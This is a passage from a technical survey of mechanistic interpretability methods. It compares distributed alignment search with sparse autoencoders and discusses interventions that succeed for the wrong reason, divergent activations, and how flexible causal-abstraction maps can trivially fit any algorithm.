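However, the result shows only that switching from individual entries of the residual stream to dictionary features didn't make the right set easier to find. It doesn't show that single entries stand for continents or answer positions, because a mask can select any number of entries, and a large set can carry a concept that no single entry represents.

Gemma's carry variable is an exception to the ranking, since DAS scored below all three alternatives. Any set of neurons or principal components spans a subspace, so DAS could have found the same alignment with enough dimensions. Its low score must come from the search or from a limit on the subspace's size. A higher score for neurons therefore doesn't mean that the carry is stored in individual neurons.

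DAS is no longer the highest-scoring method on RAVEL. One team in the shared task added non-linear functions to its training and raised the best scores in Llama to 89% for continent and 79% for both country and language. On the carry, the simpler of the team's two versions only matched DAS. Arad and colleagues ask for more checks before anyone accepts these gains, because a sufficiently flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network.

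The scores for language are a reason for caution even with ordinary subspaces. On unseen prompts in the original RAVEL experiment, swapping the multi-task subspace for language preserved the other attributes 90% of the time but changed the language only 20% of the time, for a combined score of 55%. Given that 20%, the low IIA of the language subspace that Li and colleagues examined is less surprising. The 70% in the table above is a single figure, so it doesn't show how often the swap changed the language.

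### Comparing them fairly

Both benchmarks score methods by interchange interventions, the same test that DAS trains its subspaces to pass. Geiger helped develop DAS and is an author of both benchmarks. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the high cause score on unseen cities shows that DAS does more than memorise its training pairs. But the benchmarks measure how well a method finds a concept that someone has already specified, and autoencoders have other uses.

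Once an autoencoder is trained, its features are available for any concept. They can also suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, which DAS can't do. Li and colleagues used dictionary features in this exploratory way to describe the inputs on which a hypothesis holds.

Passing a causal test arguably counts for more with a dictionary feature than with a learned subspace, because the feature was not trained on the test. In the RAVEL experiment, swapping the features for "country" changed the country in 70% of cases, although neither training the autoencoder nor selecting the features involved any swaps. Swapping a DAS subspace trained on that task changed it in 84%. The features' result is arguably better evidence that the network itself uses those directions, even though swapping the features also disturbed other attributes.

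Known weaknesses of autoencoders may explain some of their low scores. Barez and colleagues list several, including duplicated features and feature splitting, in which several narrow features divide one broader concept. If a dozen features share the concept "in Asia", swapping only a few of them will have only part of the intended effect. The dictionary may contain the concept, but the selection of features may have missed it. Training a mask on swaps should fix this, but dictionary features selected that way still scored below DAS in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

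A fair test would use the same layer, token and labelled swaps for every method, and train each one for isolation as well as cause. It would also account for how flexible each method is. A 128-dimensional subspace of Llama-2-7B's residual stream has about 508,000 free parameters (128 × 3,968), whereas a mask over the autoencoder in the RAVEL experiment would make only 16,384 on-or-off choices. The test could limit DAS to a few directions, or run every method on a meaningless attribute, such as a random division of cities into two groups, and measure how much of each method's score remains.

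Varying the number of labelled examples would also help. Autoencoders should have their greatest advantage when there are very few, since they have already learned their features. But on the multiple-choice task, which had only 110 training questions, DAS still beat dictionary features by 26 points on the answer's position in Llama. If autoencoders do have an advantage, it probably appears only with fewer examples than that, or when nobody has yet thought of the concept.

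## Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

A swap can produce the output that the high-level model predicts even though the network never uses the swapped component that way without intervention. An intervention can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and that state may activate parts that normally do nothing. Learned subspaces are especially prone to this because a search like DAS keeps any direction that changes the output in the right way, regardless of how it does so.

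### Two halves that do nothing alone

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem in a network with three hidden units. It takes a number $x$ and computes

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3,$$

so the output equals the input. The number reaches the output through $h_3$. Unit $h_1$ holds it too, but nothing reads $h_1$, which makes it causally disconnected. Unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is 0 on every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. The table shows what happens when the base is $x = 1$ and the source is $x = 5$.

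| Swapped part | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the base's coordinate along the direction is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the source's is $5/\sqrt{2}$. Moving the base along the direction by the difference adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units, which raises $h_2$ to 2 and the output by 4. The direction therefore scores as well as $h_3$, although swapping $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone has no effect.

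The same thing can happen in any layer that has a disconnected direction $d$ and a dormant direction $m$, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A swap along $(d + m)/\sqrt{2}$ moves the activations along $m$ by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top (h_s - h_b).$$

The inputs differ along $d$, which has no effect on the network's output, and the swap turns that difference into movement along $m$, which does affect it. An equal mixture of the two directions produces the most movement along $m$, so a search for the strongest effect should end up with roughly equal parts of each.

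Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ together includes this direction but has no effect, because the swap also includes $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the output by 4 when swapped alone. One could therefore describe the pair as two signals that always cancel, instead of one unit that doesn't affect the output and another that stays inactive.

### The test on indirect objects

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, which requires choosing the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and the earlier work had found that it contributes very little to the task.

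DAS found two directions for the order of the names, one in the activations of this MLP's 3,072 neurons and one in the residual stream just after it. The base and source prompts differed only in the order of the two names, so successfully swapping the activation along either direction should make the network prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

An MLP's neurons affect the rest of the network only through a matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, that turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the rest of the network. The test for the illusion removes the part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions, then repeats the swap along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the removed part was causing it.

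Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if it doesn't affect where the three main copying heads attend. In the table, "lead" means the right name's log probability minus the wrong name's. A reduction of more than 100% puts the wrong name ahead on average.

| Swapped part | MLP: reduction in lead | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: reduction in lead | Residual stream: answers flipped |
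|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect in the test, while the residual stream direction keeps nearly all of it. Swapping the whole MLP slightly increases the correct name's lead. A single direction might be too narrow to capture how the MLP represents name order, so Makelov and colleagues also tried 100 dimensions, which cut the lead by 62%. When they gave the disconnected and connected parts separate coordinates, so that differences in one could no longer move the other, the reduction fell to 17%.

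They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. $W_{\text{out}}$ can write to every direction of the residual stream, so some combination of neurons can reproduce the signal. The neurons also receive the signal as part of their input, and differences between inputs appear in the disconnected dimensions too. Neither condition requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect when they gave the MLP random weights.

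### Facts and where they are stored

The second experiment used DAS on pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. For example, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", DAS searched one MLP for a direction that would make the network answer "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. It usually found one, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole MLP activation.

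This bears on ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a matrix of the form $ab^\top$ to an MLP's $W_{\text{out}}$. Swapping along a direction $v$ changes the MLP's output by

$$\big(v^\top(h_s - h_b)\big)\, W_{\text{out}} v.$$

If $a$ equals this vector and $b^\top h_b = 1$, the edit changes the MLP's output at that token by the same amount as the swap does. Every misleading swap therefore has a matching edit, and in practice the edits changed the network's answers about as often as the swaps did. The converse holds approximately. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening along one direction, and the imitation stopped working once they removed the direction's disconnected part.

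Other researchers had found that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it, and these results explain how. The edit's success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact, though the edit itself is not an illusion, since its purpose is to change the network.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see the results as facts about distributed representations that a good method ought to find. They repeated the name-order experiment and got almost the same scores as Makelov et al., with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups disagree only about how to interpret the data.

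Wu and colleagues argue that the test can reject a direction that everyone considers faithful. In the three-unit network, the output also ignores movement along (0, −1, 2), because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. Part of the faithful direction (0, 0, 1) lies along this direction, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That calculation depends on the length of the remainder, which is only about 0.45, but a swap along a subspace uses a vector of length 1. When the remainder is rescaled to that length, the output is exactly 5. Rescaling therefore removes the drop, whereas according to a footnote in the reply it would make the drop larger. The test still fails in the three-unit network. Removing everything disconnected from the misleading direction leaves the same remainder, apart from its length, so the misleading direction also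 gives 5. The test can't separate the two cases in a network with one output, because such a network has only one connected direction.

The broader point holds despite the error. Natural activations vary along both connected and disconnected directions, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. The presence of such a part is not enough to dismiss a direction, because the effects of removing that part and of swapping the whole component also matter.

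Wu and colleagues also consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find anything. They object to measuring the reduction in the lead because it can look impressive when behaviour hardly changes. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the lead falls by about half. That example is less relevant to GPT-2 small, whose right answers are typically about 33 times as probable as the wrong ones. Reducing the lead by 46.7% would lower that ratio to about 6. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share this task, so one that removes half the lead is important even if it rarely flips the answer.

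Both points seem right. The MLP swap has a real effect through an abnormal route, but a researcher who looked only at interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would have rejected the MLP and chosen the residual stream. The experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it has misled researchers who reported high IIAs.

The factual-recall results look stronger but come from a weaker design. Each direction came from a search on a single pair of facts, with no other pairs to test it on. Wu and colleagues point out that the search could overfit the pair, and that the implied high-level model, which is the trivial model from the addition experiment, just returns the source's answer.

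Wu and colleagues still disagree with Makelov and colleagues about what counts as a correct explanation. Both groups note that one can rotate the hidden layer of the three-unit network so that $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ becomes the coordinate that carries the input. In Makelov and colleagues' version, one of the other two coordinates becomes disconnected and the other dormant. Wu and colleagues view the network as having several correct abstractions. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in the toy network, but argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They think explanations should respect the boundaries between heads and MLPs, because these components seem to do different kinds of work.

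Without that assumption, one could say that the MLP contains two signals for name order that cancel each other out. This is a poor account of what the network has learned, because it would also be true of almost every MLP in a similar position, even one with random weights. That judgement again relies on a preference for simplicity, in this case for explanations that follow the architecture.

### Activations that no input produces

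The state (3, 2, 1) is impossible in a normal run of the three-unit network, since $h_2$ is always 0. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study such "divergent" activations more generally in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Interchange interventions take their values from real runs, but the combination can still be unrealistic. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero, so that $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from $(r, 0)$ and the second's from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the neurons' axes avoids this problem for every possible swap.

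Grant and colleagues then measured divergence for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of activations in the same model.
- Boundless DAS, in the price-tagging experiment on Alpaca.

The main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into another. The baseline was the distance between natural activations and other natural activations that had the values the intervention was supposed to produce. All three methods gave distances larger than the baseline, and the autoencoder did so even when its features were unchanged.

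A faithful intervention can also produce activations far from any natural one. In the three-unit network, the faithful swap of $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, since every input makes $h_1$ and $h_3$ equal. Its distance from the nearest natural activation is 2.83, compared with 2.45 for the misleading swap. The greater distance does no harm because $h_1$, the unit left out of place, has no effect on the output.

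### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues consider a divergence harmless to many claims if adding it to natural activations doesn't change the output of the later computation. The simplest case is movement in directions that the next weight matrix ignores. Another case involves a variable that affects later layers only through its sign. If the variable is 2 on some inputs and 5 on others, a swap may combine the 2 with values that naturally occur only with a 5, but later layers treat 2 and 5 the same way because both are positive.

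Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A divergence that doesn't change the final answer may still change an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

The harmful cases involve what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs and affect behaviour only under the intervention. One of their examples is a network with four activations and three further units:

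$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is above zero and "B" otherwise. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. Unit $u_3$ is 0 on all four.

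The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either class B activation changes the answer to "A", as intended. But for (0, 0, 1, 0) the result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are 0 and $u_3$ is 0.5, so the whole effect comes from $u_3$, which plays no part in recognising class A.

Grant and colleagues point out that moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), stops the answer from changing, since that mixture scores 0. This confirms that $u_3$ was responsible for the change, although no input produces the mixture either, and the network doesn't classify it as class A.

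Swapping a single neuron can also succeed for the wrong reason. In another of their examples, the output is $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4$. On every natural input, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal and cancel, so $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine the sign. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Swapping only $h_2$ gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which matches the source's output.

A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues give their classifier a third answer, "C", that becomes more likely when $u_3$ or a separate context signal is high. With the signal at 0, the altered activation still gives "A". With the signal at 0.9, it gives "C", which no natural activation does at that signal level. An experiment run only with the signal at 0 would miss this.

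### Training interventions to stay close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues try is an extra term in the DAS loss, the counterfactual latent loss. For each intervention, they find natural activations that have the variable values the altered activation $\hat{h}$ should have, and average them to get a target $h^*$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h^*\|_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h^*)\right),$$

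where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the new term. In the Alpaca experiment, they generated an input with the right values for each intervention. With small values of $\epsilon$, the distance from natural activations fell and the IIA stayed about the same.

A second version applies the loss only within the subspaces aligned with variables, and it can replace the usual DAS loss. Grant and colleagues tested it on a small classifier with artificial 18-dimensional activations, two of which determine the class. The distance along those two dimensions was 0.007 with this loss and 0.032 with ordinary DAS, and both methods had IIAs above 99%. Alignments trained with the new loss also worked better on classes with a different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance in training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on those classes.

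This is encouraging, but generalisation was tested only on artificial data. An average of natural activations can also be a poor target, as (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) was in the example above. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the distance doesn't guarantee that an intervention avoids hidden pathways, and that their loss penalises harmless as well as harmful divergence.

### What a study should report

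The easiest check is to swap the whole component that contains the subspace. If that has no effect, as in GPT-2's MLP, researchers need to explain why swapping a small part of the component does have one. For a subspace of an MLP, they should also report the score after removing the disconnected part and rescaling the remaining directions to length 1. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream where possible, because everything earlier layers have added at a token position passes through it.

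Evidence about what writes to a direction and what reads from it is harder to get but more convincing. Makelov and colleagues found that only the layer 7 and 8 heads in GPT-2 wrote different values to the residual stream direction for the two name orders. That direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects where the copying heads attend, while unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.03. The MLP direction fails the check on what writes to it, because the MLP writes almost nothing about name order until someone intervenes.

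A study should report both the IIA and the change in log probabilities, measured on names, facts and sentence templates that the search did not use. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on only two names, it did much better on those names than on others.

Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report any divergence outside the directions that don't affect later layers, and to test the same intervention in several contexts. They also suggest looking for units that switch on only under the intervention. To judge whether a divergence matters, they propose isolating the part of the altered activation that its nearest natural neighbours can't account for, adding that part to many natural activations, and checking whether the output changes. A divergence that doesn't change the output in this test could still matter in an untested context.

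## How much freedom the mapping may have

DAS only rotates a layer's activations before swapping parts of them, but the definition of abstraction allows any invertible function. More flexible functions can find variables that no rotation could, including some that the network doesn't seem to compute.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example based on hierarchical equality. The usual algorithm computes the equality of each pair, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and then compares them. Their alternative circuit computes

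$$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]\big], \qquad C = D_2 .$$

$D_2$ is already the answer, nothing takes $D_1$ as input, and neither variable stores whether the items in the second pair are equal. But the function that maps $(D_1, D_2)$ to $(D_1, [D_1 = D_2])$ is invertible, and its second coordinate always equals $B_2$. In these coordinates, the circuit passes every interchange test for the usual algorithm.

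If the base has both pairs equal and the source has both pairs unequal, the answer to each is "true". Giving the base the source's $B_1$ should change the answer to "false". In the new coordinates the base is (true, true), the swap makes it (false, true), and translating back gives $D_1$ = false and $D_2$ = false. The circuit then answers "false", as predicted. No rotation can achieve this, because if true is 1 and false is −1, a swap along any direction leaves $D_2$ at 0 or above.

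### An old argument about computation

Philosophers met this problem long before interpretability researchers did. In 1967 Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions match. Putnam himself (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) argued that this requirement is trivial to meet. For example, a machine might go through the states A, B and A. A rock's physical state changes slightly every second, so if we label its first state A, its second B and its third A, the rock has carried out the machine's computation under this definition.

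David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computation's states have several components. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. The labelled rock doesn't meet this condition, because the labels apply to the whole rock and don't specify what would happen if one part were different.

Causal abstraction has much the same requirements, since it assigns separate coordinates to separate variables and compares the effects of interventions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that these requirements are not enough if the researcher may use any invertible map. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

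### Any algorithm in any network

The theorem concerns a network and an algorithm that solve the same task. It states that some invertible map for each layer makes every interchange intervention agree with the algorithm, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be numbered, as texts and digital images can;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it;
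- the network has room to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer to spare;
- the network solves the task.

The hand-built equality network from earlier breaks the condition about different activations, which is why it could rule out the rival algorithm that compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth. But suppose we add neurons to each hidden layer that copy the four inputs and have no effect on the output. The construction in the proof now lets the rival in:

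1. Number the 16 inputs by reading them as binary numbers. The base (0, 1, 1, 1) is 7 and the source (0, 0, 0, 1) is 1.
2. Map the activations for each input to a new vector that repeats its number in every coordinate, here (7, 7, 7, …) and (1, 1, 1, …). Assign one coordinate to "first equals third" and another to "second equals fourth". The number identifies the input, so it determines both variables.
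3. Swap the coordinate for "first equals third". The base becomes (1, 7, 7, …), which no input produces, so we are still free to decide which activations it translates back into.
4. Look up the rival algorithm's prediction. The first input equals the third in the source, and the second equals the fourth in the base, so the answer should be "true". Choose some activations that make the network answer "true", and translate (1, 7, 7, …) into those.
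5. Do the same for every other mixed vector.

There are always enough activations for the map to use. A small enough change to the activations doesn't alter the network's answer, so infinitely many activations lead to each answer, far more than there are mixed vectors. For a deeper network, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

The network answers "false" to both the base and the source, so this swap belongs to the most informative group of tests. The rival algorithm still passes, but only because we wrote its prediction into the map in step 4. The copied inputs have no effect on the network's normal answers, yet the map turns differences between them into changes in the output, much as the misleading directions in GPT-2's MLP did.

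The conditions are plausible for real networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding. In their small trained network, no two of 1,280,000 inputs produced identical activations. A language model may be unable to produce certain tokens, which would violate the condition on outputs, but earlier work found this to be rare.

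### What flexible maps learn in practice

The theorem says that a suitable map exists, but not that training would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three maps: one that leaves the neurons as they are, the kind of rotation that DAS uses, and a reversible neural network. Each layer of a reversible network splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1).$$

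$F$ and $G$ can be any functions, because subtracting $G(y_1)$ recovers $x_2$ and subtracting $F(x_2)$ then recovers $x_1$. Adding layers or widening $F$ and $G$ makes the map more flexible.

For hierarchical equality, the network had three layers of 16 neurons, and the maps were trained on 1,280,000 swaps and tested on 10,000 others. With rotations, the IIA for the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments, but with the reversible network it was nearly perfect in every layer. The earlier conclusion that the two variables merge by the third layer therefore holds only for variables that a rotation can isolate.

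They also tried networks with random weights, which can't do the task. In the best of five runs, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps scored well.

Because the objects in this task are random vectors, the test swaps involve objects the map wasn't trained on, so it can't have memorised them. It more likely learned to compute equality itself, using information about the objects that the random layer passes on. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, since they don't solve the task, but a map that only has to succeed on swaps can still produce correct answers that the network would not give.

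Even the flexible map failed for one algorithm, whose only variable is the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed at around 50% under all three maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained the reversible network on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those swaps, but with the full training set it couldn't exceed 55% even on the training data. They conclude that the reversible network lacked the capacity for the complicated map in the proof. They also found that the trained network brings inputs with the same two equality values close together. In the third layer, the smallest distance between such inputs was about a 45th of the smallest distance between inputs whose equality values differ, compared with about half for the raw inputs. A map would have to magnify tiny differences to recover an object's identity. So a trained network can make a wrong algorithm hard to find even when the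 theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists.

### A perfect score in an untrained language model

The second task was indirect object identification, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to") or ABBA ("A and B … B gave it to"). The answer is B for ABAB and A for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues intervened at the middle layer and checked which of the two names the model preferred.

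Models of all sizes with random weights reached an IIA of 100% under the reversible map. The trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task, scored lower than their untrained versions. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training, and rotations came close to it only in the fully trained model.

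The 100% comes from held-out prompts, but the result depends on which names the prompts use. When Sutter and colleagues gave the training and test prompts entirely different names, the IIA on the test prompts was low. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than a general way of changing their order. Ordinary rotations can have the same weakness, as DAS did when trained on only two names. A failure on new names therefore counts against the flexible map only if a rotation does better on the same split.

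The two experiments fail as evidence about the network for different reasons. The map for the language models depended on names seen in training, while the map for the equality networks worked on new objects but probably did the computation itself. Testing on new names would have revealed the first problem. The random network is the better control for the second, which a split between training and test items would have missed.

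### The case for linear maps

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations. One good reason for the restriction is that a rotation can't compute whether two objects are equal, so if it isolates a variable for equality, some earlier layer must have done the non-linear computation. Another is that a layer begins by multiplying activations by weights, so it can easily use a variable that has its own subspace. And in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA under rotations followed the model's accuracy during training, while the IIA under the eight-layer map was high throughout.

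Sutter and colleagues find that last result suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. They also note that rotations sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. DAS also found an effective direction in the MLP with random weights, which suggests the same thing.

The restriction also has a cost, because some networks store variables non-linearly. Csordás and others (2024) found an example in small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, trained to repeat sequences. As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it, the direction of a vector stores which symbol occurred, and its order of magnitude stores the position. If each position is a tenth the size of the one before, the sequence A, B, A becomes

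$$1\,e_A + 0.1\,e_B + 0.01\,e_A = 1.01\,e_A + 0.1\,e_B,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the directions for the two symbols. The first and third symbols lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them, and swapping along $e_A$ changes both. They are still separate variables in the sense that the digits of 472 are. To read the third symbol, one has to strip away the larger terms first, and for this reason Csordás and others compare the code to an onion.

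According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, nobody has yet shown that a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable in this way. Findings about other models have sometimes been revised. Researchers first reported that a small GPT trained on the board game Othello represents the board non-linearly, but others later found a linear representation.

Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. Sutter and colleagues cite the circle on which language models arrange the days of the week as evidence of non-linear encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard count the circle as a linear feature with more than one dimension, because it lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate that plane. The onion code is a more serious problem for DAS than the circle, because no subspace will separate its variables.

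Researchers face what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, while unrestricted maps can find any variable, and there is no accepted principle for how much complexity to allow in exchange for a higher score. Researchers who train probes had the same argument and never settled it. They proposed subtracting a probe's score on random labels, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear encoding.

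### Judging a map by what it predicts

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some invertible map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, however strange that map is. With such a map, a researcher has perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms and can set each variable without disturbing the others. They doubt we could ask for more if the only aim were to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network at one moment.

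Researchers see a small sample of a network's behaviour, and most tasks have no complete list of cases. They almost always want to know what the network will do on other inputs or after further training. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore distinguish whether a network implements an algorithm from whether saying so explains anything. A good explanation should help predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

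Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. For a network, the same prediction requires that new inputs set the right variable to the right value without help from the researcher. A map that works like a lookup table gives no reason to expect this. They cite experiments by Huang and others (2025) in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's answers to altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

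This is a better standard than linearity alone, because it could also justify a non-linear map. But it has to test the network's own behaviour. The flexible map in the random equality network generalised to new objects, but the algorithm's prediction that the network would answer correctly without intervention was false.

For a network that solves the task, the useful test cases are those where rival algorithms predict different answers or mistakes. With three or more shapes, for example, the usual algorithm no longer always agrees with the rival that compares the first input with the third. Given a triangle, a square, a triangle and a pentagon, the usual algorithm answers "true" because both pairs are unequal. The rival answers "false" because the first and third shapes match and the second and fourth don't.

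Geiger, Harding and Icard are less convincing when they use the experiments to suggest that unnatural maps are hard to learn. They write that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the required interventions even with multi-layered reversible networks. That was the result for the identity of the first object, but the same kind of map easily reached 100% in untrained language models.

### Several explanations for one network

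Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. Sutter and colleagues report that Méloux and others (2025) found several algorithms that align with the same network, and single algorithms that align with several subspaces of one network. One common strategy is to propose an algorithm and look for it in the network. The other is to isolate the parts that matter and then interpret them. Sun and Toneva (2026) conclude in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that neither strategy identifies a unique explanation.

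Some of this ambiguity is harmless. An algorithm with a variable for the left pair's equality and one with variables for both pairs can both be correct, because the first is a less detailed version of the second. The ambiguity matters when the same component has conflicting roles in two algorithms, such as holding the equality of the left pair in one and comparing the first object with the third in the other.

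Sun and Toneva avoid having to choose an algorithm. They ask whether two networks share an interpretation, whatever it is, and call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by changing only components that don't matter for the task, so that each variant should keep its parent's algorithm.
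2. Check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat this $n$ times, and let $s$ be the number of comparisons in which the network's own variant was at least as close.

Each repetition makes one comparison per network, so $s$ can be anything from 0 to $2n$. The score, which they call congruity, is

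$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right| .$$

If the networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

The first test used networks that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. There were 100 networks for each of six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also seems to reflect how closely two algorithms are related. For indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. These results agree with earlier work that traced the mechanisms by hand and found one shared by the Pythia models and another shared by GPT-2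 small and medium.

The method still requires a choice about which maps to allow. Its measure of closeness is linear, so it could treat two networks as different because one uses a non-linear code for the same variable. Making the language model variants also required knowing which components mattered, and the earlier studies supplied that information. The two families differ in more than their algorithms, so the permutation networks are the cleaner test.

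Sun and Toneva's theory runs into the theorem as well. They define an interpretation's compression $\kappa$ as the largest distance between any two of its implementations, and prove a bound of the form

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}}(R_1, R_2) + \text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two interpretations and $d_{\text{repr}}$ the distance between the networks' representations. Similar representations therefore imply similar interpretations only if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small. If any map is allowed, very different networks count as implementations of the same algorithm, $\kappa$ becomes as large as it can be, and the bound says almost nothing.

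### What would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would report IIA for a series of increasingly flexible maps, each fitted separately to a trained network and one with random weights, using the same data. The important result is the difference in IIA between the two networks. In the Pythia experiment, this difference was large for rotations but absent for the eight-layer map, so that map's perfect score in the trained model is no evidence about what training produced. The experiment should also include incorrect algorithms, and test inputs whose names or objects never appear in training.

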